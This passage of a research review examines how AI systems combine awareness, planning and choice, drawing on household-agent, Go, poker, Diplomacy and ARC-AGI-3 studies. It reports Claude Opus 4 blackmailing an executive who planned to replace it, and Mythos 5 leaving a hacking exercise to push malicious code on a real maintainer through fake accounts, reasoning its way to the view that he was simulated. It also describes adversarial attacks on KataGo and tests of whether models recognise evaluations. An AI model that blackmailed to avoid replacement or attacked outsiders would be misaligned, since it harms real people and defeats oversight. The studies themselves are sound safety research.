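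The rules here specify which action to take, so choosing correctly requires no planning. JEV answered the factual questions almost perfectly, and it always chose correctly when it received the facts without the record. When it had to work from the record, it chose correctly only 79.1 percent of the time. Adding a list of the relevant facts to the record raised this to 97.4 percent, and adding a list of irrelevant facts lowered it to 75.1 percent.

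JEV never applied a rule whose condition was false. In 125 of its 251 errors, it skipped a rule that applied and followed a later one that also applied. In 103, it acted on a true fact that the rules did not mention, and in the remaining 23, it took the default action when it should have followed a rule. It could read and choose separately but often failed when one request required both, like the busy pilot who neglects her instrument checks while planning.

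JEV's own answers were enough to correct most of its wrong choices. When the researchers added those answers to the record, its score rose to 96.8 percent. When they instead wrote a short program to apply the rules to the answers, the score reached 99.6 percent. Clef's score rose from about 59 percent to 100 percent in the same way. Awareness and choice can therefore be built separately, using a language model for awareness and ordinary code for choice, but this works only because someone has already written down the rules.

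Not every model shows the gap. Gemma-4-31B chose correctly from the record 99.1 percent of the time. GPT-6.1 did so 92.8 percent of the time, but it had misread a relevant fact in 60 of its 86 errors, and reminding it of its own answers barely helped. Its errors in these states were mostly failures of awareness, although in the natural states most of its apparent errors followed correct reading.

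### When the next step of the plan is missing

Most real tasks have no list of rules. In 644 household states, Li and colleagues gave the systems everything a planner would need, including where the agent had seen each object and which places it had not yet searched. In a separate test, they told the systems the next subgoal, such as fetching an object or taking it to an appliance. The table shows the percentage of correct actions without help and how many percentage points each kind of help added.

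| System | Without help | Facts | Next subgoal | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JEV | 71.6 | +5.3 | +16.3 | +21.3 |
| Torchcast-27B | 48.6 | +15.5 | +27.5 | +34.6 |
| Clef-27B | 80.6 | +0.9 | +5.9 | +5.1 |
| GPT-6.1 | 95.3 | +0.9 | +0.9 | +1.9 |

JEV gained 16.3 points when given the subgoal but only 5.3 when given the facts. It already got most of the facts right, correctly answering 99.7 percent of the questions about which places the agent had visited, but it named the right subgoal only 66.8 percent of the time. This suggests that JEV often lacked a plan, rather than simply choosing badly among options it had worked through.

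Some caution is needed about the size of the gain, because the researchers derived each subgoal from the correct action. Telling a system that the next step is to put the mug down rules out most of the other actions on its list, which would help even a system that had a good plan but chose the wrong action.

JEV's separate answers help to tell these cases apart. It made 183 errors without help:

- In 41 percent, it knew the facts but named the wrong subgoal, which points to planning.
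- In 37 percent, it knew the facts and named the right subgoal but still chose the wrong action.
- In the other 22 percent, it got at least one fact wrong.

The same system can therefore fail in all three ways. Clef fits the second pattern better, because it named the right subgoal 89.1 percent of the time and had both the facts and the subgoal right in nearly half of its errors.

Even this sorting works only if the system uses the subgoal it is asked about. GPT-6.1 named the official subgoal 35.2 percent of the time, yet it chose the right action in 95.3 percent of the same states. It presumably divided up the task differently or used no subgoal at all, so its wrong answers to the subgoal question are not evidence that it could not plan.

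### Agents that do not follow their stated plans

An agent may not carry out its own plan. In *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026) had three language models write a plan and then act one step at a time with the plan in view. An automatic checker counted a plan as followed if all the steps it could check happened in the stated order, even with other actions in between. The agents followed 12 to 45 percent of their plans in household, web-browsing and programming tasks, and 42 to 68 percent in a fourth set of tasks, also on the web. They followed longer plans less often. In the household tasks, they followed 37 to 50 percent of plans with four or five steps, but only 5 to 21 percent of those with six or seven.

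The checker is not very reliable. Its agreement with two human judges was 0.31 and 0.34, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, although the judges agreed with each other only slightly more, at 0.35. Some departures from a plan are also sensible, such as looking elsewhere when the mug is not in the cabinet where the plan says to look.

Programs that force the agent to follow its plan can do much better. With the model DeepSeek-V4, the best of them raised success in the household tasks from 48 to 92 percent, but it carries out several plans and keeps the most promising result. A program that made a single plan and followed it without revision reached 56 percent, so the large gains did not come only from following a plan.

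Oota and colleagues also had another language model grade the plans, and the grades were only weakly related to success. DeepSeek-V4's plans averaged 2.84 out of 3 across the runs in which it had a 48 percent success rate. It may have planned well and acted badly, or its written plans may have had little effect on which actions it chose, as Carlsmith suggested of the business plans that GPT-3 could write.

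## Awareness of the position and of one's own circumstances

Li and colleagues paired each action with factual questions about the task, such as what the agent was holding. A system may also have accurate information about itself, such as that it is an AI model, or that it is taking a test and its actions will affect nobody outside the test. Writers on AI call both kinds of information "situational awareness", although a program can have one without the other, and Carlsmith's "strategic awareness" requires more than either.

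### A superhuman Go program that misjudges rings

In Go, a player captures a connected group of the opponent's stones by filling the last empty point next to it, so players need to judge well in advance which groups are safe. KataGo, an open-source program that follows AlphaZero's design, plays far better than the best humans, but it badly misjudges groups that form a closed ring.

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an opponent to exploit KataGo's weaknesses. They could run KataGo's network on any position but could not inspect its weights. The opponent trained against fixed copies of KataGo and used that network to predict KataGo's replies. Its training took about 14 percent of the computing power used to train KataGo.

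An earlier opponent had exploited a quirk of the scoring rules to beat KataGo when KataGo played without search. It got KataGo to pass while behind on points, then passed as well, which ended the game. After the researchers stopped KataGo from passing too early, a newly trained opponent learned to get KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then capture the ring. This opponent won 97.3 percent of 1,000 games when KataGo ran 4,096 simulations per move, a setting at which KataGo is already much stronger than any human player. KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning typically stayed above 99 percent for most of the game, and often didn't fall until one move before it lost the ring.

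The opponent otherwise loses to amateurs. A Go expert on the research team learned the trick from its games and used it without computer help to win more than 90 percent of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server.

KataGo's input shows every stone correctly, so its misjudgment of the ring is a planning failure in the formal model and an assessment failure in Molina's scheme, as with the chess program that rates a lost position as winning. In Endsley's scheme, it is a failure of comprehension, which is part of awareness.

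The error may involve only a small part of the network. Wang and colleagues compared KataGo's internal activity in two positions that differed by one stone, which closed the ring in one of them. The activity was fairly similar up to layer 25, then differed strongly in a few channels of layer 26. Later training on ring positions changed these channels in much the same way as breaking the ring did.

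An amateur judges rings of stones better than KataGo does, while KataGo is far better at Go overall. This has the form of a double dissociation, so the ability to judge this kind of shape can be separate from general playing strength. But people and KataGo learn the game so differently that the comparison provides little evidence about the components of either.

### What more search and training achieved

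More search helped, but it took far more computation. KataGo still lost 82 percent of 50 games with a million simulations per move, and 72 percent of another 50 with ten million, which would take over an hour per move on high-end home hardware. This is probably because when a line of play stops before the ring is captured, the network misjudges the final position too, and averaging thousands of similar mistakes does not remove them. Extra simulations help most when some of them reach the capture.

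From December 2022, KataGo's developer started a small share of its training games from positions with rings. The original opponent soon won hardly any games. But after the opponent trained further against the improved KataGo, it won 47 percent of games against a version running 4,096 simulations.

*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested this defense again, along with two others. One alternated between training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it, for nine rounds. The other replaced KataGo's type of network with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. Each defended program then ran 65,536 simulations per move against an attacker trained to beat it.

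| Defense | Games won by the new attacker |
|---|---|
| Training on ring positions (May 2024 version) | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defense | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 78% |

All three attackers used rings. The vision transformer result counts against a suggestion by KataGo's developer that the original type of network might have learned a local rule for judging whether a group is safe, which failed on larger groups. Tseng and colleagues instead suspect self-play training, because a program that only plays itself may never explore such positions.

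The defenses made the program harder to beat, especially when combined with search. According to *Beyond the Board*, a summary of this work, one attacker's win rate against the December 2023 version fell from 65 percent when the program ran 4,096 simulations to 27 percent when it ran 65,536. Another attacker won 81 percent of games against the program from the nine-round defense when the program ran 512 simulations, but only 4 percent when it ran 4,096.

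Tseng and colleagues also found a weakness unrelated to rings. The December 2023 version of KataGo would give away two stones where the rule against repeating a position prevented it from recapturing. An attacker using this trick won 91 percent of games against the program running 512 simulations. KataGo had trained under that rule, and its input marked the moves the rule forbade. Accurate information about the rules and the board was therefore not enough for it to foresee how they would combine a few moves later.

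### When an agent loses track of the task

KataGo receives the whole board before every move. A language-model agent often has to keep its own record of what has changed, and it can go on making sensible plans for a situation that no longer exists. Song and Cai (2026), in *World-Model Collapse as a Phase Transition*, tested whether agents lose track before they start acting wrongly. They used three simulated tasks:

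- moving objects between rooms and containers in a required order;
- crossing a building whose doors depend on keys and switches;
- running a series of software tools, each of which needs results from earlier ones.

At each step, the language model reads a structured record of the current state and picks an action. After seeing the result, it updates the record. The simulator keeps the true state, so the researchers could measure how well the record matched it. They counted the agent as having lost track of the state once the average match over the last few steps fell below one half. They then compared when this happened with when the agent first attempted an invalid action, such as opening a locked door without the key.

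Success fell sharply as the amount to track increased. In the object-moving task, Claude Haiku 4.5 always succeeded with a total of 5 rooms, containers and objects, and never with 20 or more. When these items had the fewest dependencies between them, its breaking point was about 14 items, compared with 19 for GPT-4o mini, 16 for GPT-4o and 10 for Llama 3 70B. Song and Cai say that stronger models break down later, but GPT-4o mini broke down later than the larger GPT-4o. The ability to keep track of a state may therefore not depend only on a model's general strength, although four models are too few to settle this.

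Song and Cai examined 61 to 88 failed runs for each combination of task and model, using Haiku 4.5 and GPT-4o mini, to see whether the models lost track of the state before their first invalid action. They did in 71 to 78 percent of these runs, usually by two steps. Both failures happened at the same step in 22 to 26 percent, and the invalid action came first in at most 3 percent. In the object-moving task, the match between Haiku's record and the true state fell from 84 percent three steps before its first invalid action to 39 percent at that action.

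This order partly results from the design. The model chooses its actions from the record, so a bad record will tend to produce bad actions. The test also counts only invalid actions as failures. An agent that carries a key away from the door it opens has planned badly, but a legal move doesn't count as a failure. Some planning failures may therefore have come before the model lost track of the state. A more direct test would give the model the true state at every step and count the remaining failures. In Li and colleagues' household tasks, supplying the facts removed only about a fifth of JEV's errors.

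### Testing what a model knows about itself

*Me, Myself, and AI* (Laine, Chughtai and colleagues, 2024) introduced the Situational Awareness Dataset, an early large test of self-knowledge. The dataset has more than 13,000 questions in seven categories. Among other things, a model has to recognize text that it wrote, predict its own behavior, and tell whether a prompt comes from a test or from real use. All 16 models tested did better than chance, but even the best, Claude 3 Opus, was far below the human baseline on some tasks.

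Later studies have concentrated on whether models can recognize a test. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham and colleagues collected 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from tests and some from real use. Their score is the probability that a randomly chosen test gets a higher "this is a test" rating than a randomly chosen case of real use, so calling everything a test doesn't improve it. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83, and people scored 0.92.

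*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports newer figures from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. The researchers gave eight models 100 simulated hacking exercises, each with a permitted target, to see whether the models would attack outsiders instead. In only 2 percent of runs, Anthropic's Mythos 5 raised the possibility that the exercise was testing its alignment, meaning whether it would stay within its intended limits. When the researchers asked it afterward what the exercise was for, it identified it as an alignment test 45 percent of the time. Newer Anthropic models recognized the purpose much more often.

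Both figures are imperfect measures of what Mythos 5 knew. The model may have had suspicions that it never wrote down, so 2 percent may be too low. Asking about an exercise's purpose also prompts the model to think about something it may not have considered while working, which could make 45 percent too high. Because every exercise was a test, the study cannot show how often a model would mistake real use for a test. OpenAI has reported such statements in real use. Järviniemi and colleagues say its models described their situation as a simulation in 0.76 percent of internal traffic.

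Recognizing a simulation is also different from recognizing its purpose. GPT-6 Astra correctly stated in 89 percent of runs that its tool results were fabricated. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 24 percent, and the other models in less than 10 percent. Models often stated at one point in a run that outside services such as the code-sharing site GitHub were real, and at another that they were simulated. At least one of those statements had to be wrong, so counting how often a model mentions simulations does not measure how accurate its information is.

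The people running a test sometimes give a model wrong information about its situation. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into other organizations' systems during hacking exercises. The instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected the models to the open internet. A model that accepted this description would have been wrong about its circumstances even if its reasoning was perfect.

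### Planning without self-knowledge

A system can plan well without any knowledge of itself. AlphaZero and KataGo plan far ahead in their games, but nothing in their input or training concerns what they are or who is using them. OpenAI Five's hidden states contained forecasts of attacks in Dota 2, but playing the game did not require it to represent that it was a program either.

Language models seem to be the opposite case. A chatbot can correctly say that it is an AI model, who made it and roughly how it works, but it may play Go much worse than KataGo. If so, KataGo is better at Go but has less self-knowledge than the chatbot, which again has the form of a double dissociation.

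However, this is weak evidence about how intelligence divides into parts, because each system does well on what it was trained for. The same method would show that chess and French are separate abilities by comparing a chess program with a translation program. KataGo also can't take a language-based test of self-knowledge, because it can't receive a question or give an answer. Similarly, a deaf patient could fail a spoken memory test even if his memory were good.

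The comparison also uses a narrow measure of planning. A language model that plays Go badly may still plan well in other domains, and Mythos 5 could carry out an attack with many steps. A system that had accurate self-knowledge but could not plan in any domain would be more convincing evidence that self-knowledge can exist without planning. A model that had only learned to answer questions about itself might qualify, since answering "Are you an AI?" requires no look-ahead. It would be useful to know whether the model could apply this knowledge in new situations, but acting on it would already require choice and perhaps planning.

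A fairer comparison would test language models of similar design on both planning and self-knowledge. An even better one would change what a single model knows about its circumstances and keep the rest of the task the same. Järviniemi and colleagues did something close to this, but they measured the effect on the model's choices, not on how well it planned.

### Whether awareness changes choice

In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Anthropic placed Claude Opus 4 in a fictional company and gave it access to emails revealing that an executive planned to replace it and was having an affair. In one version, Anthropic instructed the model to consider, before acting, whether it was in a test. The model blackmailed the executive in 55.1 percent of runs in which it said the situation was real, but in only 6.5 percent of those in which it said it was being tested.

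This large difference does not prove that the belief caused the behavior. The researchers sorted the runs afterward by what the model had stated. Whatever led the model to call the situation a test in some runs might also have made it less likely to use blackmail. A model already inclined to refuse might also have looked harder for signs of a test.

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) later ran a study that came closer to a controlled experiment. It began with a real incident in July 2026, when Mythos 5 had internet access while trying to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unauthorized actions that affected real people and organizations in 9 of 43 runs. In the most serious run, it submitted malicious code to an unrelated software project and created fake accounts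 to press the project's maintainer to accept it. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) says no real-world harm resulted.

On long tasks, software periodically condenses a model's work into a summary, and the model continues from that summary. Järviniemi and colleagues started from the point just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code and added up to 16 pieces of information to the summary. These suggested or stated that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the exercise, and that the model was on the real internet. In some runs, the researchers let the model continue for up to 50 turns, with simulated responses from its tools. In others, they asked it about the maintainer and the limits of the exercise.

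With about four pieces of information added, Mythos 5 began to answer more often than not, when asked, that an attack would harm a real person and was outside the exercise. With all 16 added, it still continued the attack in all 25 runs. The researchers counted preparing a harmful action as continuing, so some of these runs may not have reached the final step.

They then added a section saying "DO NOT ATTACK" to the summary, which reduced the attacks to 3 out of 25. The model could therefore act on the summary's contents, and an instruction changed its behavior where facts about the maintainer had not. The facts may have had less effect because the model had to work out their implications itself.

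Other models showed the same gap between answers and actions. Six of the seven in the main comparison often continued the attack in situations where they said, when asked, that it would harm a real person. Opus 5.5 never attacked. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, however, the gap was clear only in Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5, and slight or absent in the others.

These answers do not establish what a model was taking into account while it was attacking. Depending on the model, only 11 to 57 percent of the attacking runs contained explicit reasoning about harm to real people or systems. In the rest, the model may have had the relevant information without using it to choose, much as JEV could answer factual questions and then skip the rule that depended on the answers.

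When models did reason about the maintainer, they often reached the wrong conclusion. When asked whether he was real, Mythos 5 frequently answered that he was part of the exercise. In 90 percent of its answers, it cited a file in his project that contained instructions for an AI coding assistant, although many human programmers use such assistants. In 34 percent, it argued that the exercise had to have a reliable solution, so the designers must control the maintainer. This argument assumes that attacking him was the intended solution.

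Järviniemi and colleagues identified 15 kinds of invalid argument, all supporting the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. Mythos 5 used them more often than any other model in the comparison, including less capable Anthropic models, so a general lack of reasoning ability does not explain them. In the runs with all 16 additions, the model also became more likely to call the maintainer simulated as the task went on, although the evidence did not support this.

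The plan may therefore influence the model's picture of its situation, as well as the other way around. The researchers call this "motivated reasoning" and suspect that training rewarded conclusions that let a model finish its task. They had no access to the training data, so this explanation is tentative. The information that the maintainer was real may also have had less influence as newer text accumulated. In either case, Mythos 5's awareness of its circumstances depended at least partly on what it was doing.

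In the broader set of 100 exercises, Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60 percent of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32 percent, Opus 4.8 in 8 percent and Opus 5.5 in none. Since the newer Anthropic models also recognized the test more often, the researchers cannot tell how much of the improvement would carry over to real use. GPT-5.5 never tried to deliver malicious code either, but it mostly cited practical obstacles as its reasons for stopping, so its restraint is weak evidence that it recognized the harm.

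GPT-6 Astra's results are hard to interpret for the opposite reason. It usually recognized that its tool results were fabricated, and it may have attacked because it concluded that nobody would be hurt. Knowing that a situation is simulated could make a model more likely to attack, while knowing that someone is testing its restraint could make it less likely to. A single score for awareness of one's circumstances would combine these two kinds of knowledge.

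## Games in which the player must work out what is hidden

In chess and Go, players can see the whole board, but in poker they can't see each other's cards. In Diplomacy, players can see the pieces but not each other's intentions. In ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games for testing AI, the player has to discover the rules and the goal. To plan in such games, a player needs beliefs about what is hidden, and those beliefs may depend on how the player expects others to plan.

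### When every move is worth zero

In rock-paper-scissors, the only hidden fact is the opponent's current move. *Combining Deep Reinforcement Learning and Search for Imperfect-Information Games* (Brown, Bakhtin and colleagues, 2020) uses a variant in which any result involving scissors counts double. The table shows the points a player gains or loses.

| | Opponent plays rock | Opponent plays paper | Opponent plays scissors |
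|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 0 | −1 | +2 |
| Paper | +1 | 0 | −2 |
| Scissors | −2 | +2 | 0 |

The best strategy is to choose at random, with a 40 percent chance of rock, 40 percent of paper and 20 percent of scissors. Against an opponent who does this, the average results are:

- Rock: 0.4 × 0 + 0.4 × (−1) + 0.2 × 2 = 0
- Paper: 0.4 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 + 0.2 × (−2) = 0
- Scissors: 0.4 × (−2) + 0.4 × 2 + 0.2 × 0 = 0

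If both players use this mix, neither can gain by changing strategy alone. Game theorists call such a pair of strategies a *Nash equilibrium*.

Suppose a program looks one move ahead as it would in chess, giving each move the value of the position it leads to under best play. All three moves get 0, so these values give no basis for choosing the 40-40-20 mix over playing rock every time. But an opponent who notices the pattern will play paper and win a point every game. Playing each move a third of the time fails too. The opponent can then always play rock, which wins two points against scissors, loses one against paper and draws against rock, for an average gain of a third of a point per game.

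The value of a move depends on how often the player makes it. In rock-paper-scissors, rock is worth 0 as part of the best mix, but −1 to a player who always chooses it against an opponent who has noticed. In the formal model, planning gives each action a value and choice picks the highest. In this game, correct values do not determine which move to choose, so the planner must also calculate the probability of playing each one. A separate choice module would only draw a move at random using those probabilities.

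### Planning over beliefs in poker

Poker also ties planning to awareness, because what a player should infer from an opponent's raise depends on the opponent's strategy. Suppose each player has one card from a 52-card pack, and the opponent raises. If she always raises with an ace and raises one time in five with anything else, the chance that she has an ace rises from about 8 percent to 29 percent (ignoring the player's own card). If she raises with every card, it stays at 8 percent.

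The robot in the corridor had a fixed map as its world model, but a poker player's model includes the opponent's strategy, which may change in response to the player's own. If the opponent learns that the player raises only with aces, she will fold whenever he raises. So he has to consider what a raise would reveal, which depends on what he would have done with other cards.

ReBeL, a program Brown and colleagues built at Facebook, handles hidden information by planning over *public belief states*. A public belief state gives the probability of each hand that each player might hold, based only on what everyone has seen. Brown and colleagues give the example of two players who each roll two dice and show one. Each player knows both of her own dice, so she has to consider only six possibilities for the other player's hidden die. An observer who saw only the two shown dice would have to consider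 36 combinations. The public belief state covers all 36, although each player can rule out most of them.

To show that a program can plan with such states, Brown and colleagues imagine a version of the one-card game in which players cannot see even their own cards. On her turn, a player announces how likely she would be to fold, call or raise with each possible card. A referee who can see her card then picks an action according to those probabilities, and everyone updates their beliefs. This game is strategically the same as the original, but the players no longer have private information. A public belief state contains 104 probabilities, one for each card each player might hold. A move consists of 156 probabilities, one for each combination of card and action.

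With so many numbers, a program cannot try out the possible moves as it would in chess. ReBeL looks a limited number of actions ahead and repeatedly adjusts both players' probabilities to bring them closer to a Nash equilibrium. Where the search stops, a neural network estimates the value of each possible hand, given the current beliefs. The search results then become training examples for the network, much as in AlphaGo Zero. In a game without hidden information, ReBeL works much like AlphaZero.

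ReBeL beat a top professional at two-player no-limit Texas hold'em, using far less built-in poker knowledge than earlier programs. The proof that it approaches a Nash equilibrium covers only two-player games in which one player's gain is the other's loss. The method also assumes that each player knows the other's strategy. ReBeL doesn't know a human opponent's strategy, so it can calculate correctly and still be wrong about their cards. Brown and colleagues add a way to play without this knowledge.

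An engineer can still write the belief update, the value network and the search as separate pieces of code. But the belief update needs the strategy that the search produces, and the search in turn needs the updated beliefs. Two earlier poker programs show what is required to build the parts more independently.

DeepStack's developers trained its value network on randomly generated belief states instead of games the program had played. Brown and colleagues compare this to learning Go from boards with stones placed at random, since most of the situations would never come up in play. DeepStack's developers compensated with hand-designed features and expert knowledge of poker.

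Pluribus beat elite players at poker with more than two players without using a value network for belief states. Its developers prepared several complete strategies in advance, without search. During play, its search treats each player as following one of these strategies from the point where the look-ahead stops. Strategies and search can therefore be built separately in games with hidden information, but the strategies must be strong before any search begins, so the designers have to supply more of the knowledge themselves.

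### CICERO's moves and messages

In Diplomacy, seven players control European powers on the eve of the First World War and try to capture areas of the map called supply centers. They negotiate before submitting their moves, but their promises are not binding. CICERO, which Meta introduced in 2022, has separate components. It predicts what the other players will do and plans its own moves. A language model then writes messages to match the planned moves, and CICERO filters the messages before sending them.

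CICERO scored more than twice the human average in an online Diplomacy league and ranked in the top 10 percent of those who played more than one game. Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, point out that this result could be due to its planning or to its use of language. To find out which, they ran 180 games in which CICERO controlled all seven powers. In each game, three randomly chosen powers could send messages and four played in silence. Those three either used CICERO's full language ability, sent only messages about moves, or sent random messages from old games.

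CICERO's messages made very little difference to how well it played. Sending only messages about moves gave the best results, but it added only 0.2 supply centers compared with sending random ones (95 percent confidence interval −0.5 to 0.9). Playing as France instead of Russia added 2.8. An engineer could therefore replace CICERO's message writer with a much worse one and barely weaken its play, at least in games against itself.

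However, games between copies of CICERO may understate the value of talking. The copies share a planner, so each may predict the others fairly well from the board alone. A person is harder to predict and may also be persuaded by a well-chosen message. A better test would compare talking and silent versions of CICERO in games against people.

Wongkamjan and colleagues also ran two dozen games between CICERO and people, who played for over 200 hours in total. CICERO won nearly every game, even against top players, but it was less persuasive and less deceptive than the people, who could reliably identify it. The results show a dissociation between planning moves and influencing other players.

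CICERO stores its intended moves separately from its messages, which helped the researchers measure persuasion. They could read the intended moves before a conversation and compare them with the final moves, without training a probe. They also asked the human players to enter their intended moves. If Germany planned to enter the North Sea but moved to Sweden after England suggested it, the researchers counted England's message as persuasive.

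Replacing CICERO's planner would have wider effects than replacing its message writer, because the message writer depends on the planner's output. With a weak planner, CICERO might write fluent messages in support of bad moves. The experiments changed the messages but did not separately score CICERO's forecasts of the other players, so they do not show whether it wins mainly because it predicts opponents well or because it finds good moves given those predictions.

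Diplodocus is a Meta program that plays the version of Diplomacy without messages. According to *AI Finds A Way* (2026), it repeatedly played Germany as a naval power, although Germany traditionally relies on armies. Markus Zijlstra, an expert player who helped develop CICERO, still avoids the full opening because it commits him so heavily to one alliance. Diplodocus could apparently make plans that depended on another player's cooperation without communicating with that player.

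Language-model agents have also played games such as Werewolf and Avalon, in which players try to work out one another's secret roles from what they say. *A Survey on Game Playing Agents and Large Models* (2024) divides such agents' work into perception, inference and action, and places memory, reasoning and decision making under inference. A Werewolf player can understand every message and still not know who the werewolves are, so under this scheme the most important part of her awareness comes from inference, the stage at which she also plans and decides.

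### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 hides more from the player than poker or Diplomacy does. At each step, the player receives a 64-by-64 grid in 16 colors and a set of legal actions, but must work out which shapes are objects, what the actions do and how to win. The score compares the number of actions the player uses on each level with a human baseline, and 100 percent means completing every level in no more actions than the baseline. ARC Prize, the organization behind the test, calculated the baseline from games played by about 500 members of the public, taking the median number of actions among those who completed each level.

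ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* lists four abilities that the games require:

- *exploration*: acting to obtain information;
- *modeling*: turning observations into a model that predicts what will happen next;
- *goal-setting*: identifying which future states to aim for;
- *planning and execution*: finding a path to the goal and correcting it along the way.

Awareness and planning both depend on the world model that modeling provides. The test gives one score for all four abilities, so it is impossible to tell from a low score which of them failed.

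Scores have risen very quickly. The best verified result on the test's semi-private games rose from 0.51 percent in March 2026 to 7.78 percent in early July. ARC Prize's *Results* lists a score of 100 percent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, dated November 17, on a setup adapted to OpenAI's models. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the same model scored 70.3 percent on the standard setup. The gap was larger for Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Argon, which scored 97.5 percent on an adapted setup and 49.8 percent on the standard one.

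### What the adapted setup supplied

The adapted setup changes what the model can remember, but does not give it any rules, hints or goals. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains the difference for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The standard setup discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, though the model could still see its past moves and the brief notes it had written. The setup also dropped the oldest messages once the record exceeded 175,000 characters.

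OpenAI's version kept the reasoning and used *compaction*, which condenses a long history into a summary instead of cutting off the beginning. On the public games, GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 13.3 to 38.3 percent. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48 percent. The model also wrote about a sixth as much, because it no longer had to reinterpret the game before every move.

The standard setup therefore works like an ablation of memory, because it leaves the network unchanged but removes part of what it would otherwise carry forward. But OpenAI trains its models with their reasoning retained, so the standard setup also puts them in unfamiliar conditions, which may account for some of the lost points.

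ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra, the predecessor of GPT-6.2 Astra, on both setups at six levels of reasoning effort.

| Reasoning effort | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The amount of reasoning hardly mattered on the adapted setup, but more reasoning generally helped on the standard one, probably because the model could work out again some of what it had lost. It can reconstruct a forgotten plan if it still knows the state and the rules, but reasoning alone cannot recover a forgotten observation, such as what a certain button did 200 moves earlier. The model would have to press the button again, and every extra action lowers its score. This might explain why the standard setup was still 36 points behind at maximum effort,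 but the model may also have failed to reconstruct plans that were recoverable in principle.

The bottom row of the table casts doubt on how much the retained reasoning contributed. With reasoning effort set to none, the model should have had little or no private reasoning to keep, yet the adapted setup still raised its score by 61.5 points. If so, most of that gain must have come from compaction or some other difference between the setups. Neither OpenAI nor ARC Prize reports separate effects for retained reasoning and compaction.

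Even a test that isolated memory would not isolate awareness, because memory also holds the model's plans. GPT-6 Astra wrote notes in its own compressed code. One note recorded the turn number and the player's position, direction and what the player was carrying, which corresponds to awareness of the current state. Another matched operations to the controls that performed them, which corresponds to a world model. A third listed, in order, three changes to make to colored mechanisms, which corresponds to a plan. The standard setup also provided some memory, since it let the model keep such notes, but the model had to choose at each step what to write down.

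In the formal model, a correct belief state makes the rest of the history unnecessary. A good summary similarly keeps what the agent has learned and drops the record of how it learned it. But ARC-AGI-3 hides the rules too, so a new player cannot know which details will matter. For example, the color of a wall may seem decorative until a later level in which only blue walls open.

ARC Prize offers some evidence that working out the rules is harder for these models than planning with them. It found that once an advanced model "understands" how a game works, it is generally about as efficient as a person, although it had expected AI systems to need many more actions than people even when they solved a game. On the adapted setup at maximum effort, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 percent of levels. However, if observers infer understanding from efficient play, the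 reasoning is circular, a problem Flach warned about for pilots. A model might also understand the rules but fail to find a plan, which would look like a failure to understand if observers saw only its score.

A more direct experiment would keep the standard setup but give the model one kind of information at a time: an accurate description of the current state, the rules of the game, or the next subgoal. Li and colleagues did something similar with household tasks. If the rules alone closed most of the gap, the model would mainly be losing its world model. If it needed the subgoal, it would probably be losing its plans.

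### Writing the rules down as a program

Other setups divide the work more explicitly. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, by Zeng, Wang and colleagues, describes Schema, a system in which a language model solves two problems before it plans. The first, *state grounding*, is deciding which objects and properties to track in the colored grid. The second, *mechanism discovery*, is working out how actions change them, which the model writes as a program. It tests the program against what has happened in the game so far, then uses it to plan.

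With Schema, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95.4 percent on the public games, compared with 13.3 percent on the standard setup and 38.3 percent with OpenAI's two settings. The 95.4 percent is slightly inflated, because games with a score below 80 got a second run at higher reasoning effort and the better score counted. Even so, the same network gained far more from Schema than from better memory alone. Schema added several things, including executable rules, checks against past observations and a place to try out plans, so it is unclear from this comparison which of them GPT-5.6 Sol had lacked.

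A program of this kind is easier to examine than a network's internal activity. If it predicts that a door will open and the door stays shut, the world model is wrong. If its predictions keep coming true but the agent still makes no progress, the fault is more likely in the goal or the plan. A researcher could also give one agent's program to another agent, or replace it with the game's real rules, as Hamrick and colleagues did with MuZero's learned model.

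GPT-6 Astra divided the work in a similar way when ARC Prize let it write and run code. In a maze game with guards and moving patrols, it wrote one program for navigation, another for combat and a third for predicting the patrols. A fourth compared its predictions with its observations. Across other games, it built tools for reading the board, modeling the state, searching and planning. These results measure the model and its tools together, whereas the human testers had no such tools. They show that the model can put its awareness and planning into separate programs, but not that the two are separate inside its network.

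The agents in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) run on a smaller, openly available model and also keep a written record of the rules. They test their ideas about a game with short batches of actions, and save confirmed rules, rejected hypotheses and reusable scripts in files that remain available after the earlier conversation is gone. The system scored 75.6 percent on the competition's public leaderboard, using one graphics processor for nine hours and no training on the test games. Frieder attributes the result to many complementary choices about design, training and computing rather than to any single component.

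## What competent action implies about knowledge of the world

GPT-6 Astra wrote its world model down as a program, but few agents do, and finding a world model inside a network requires studying that particular network. Several more general theorems show what an agent of any design must know about its environment if it performs well enough.

### Brooks's case against internal models

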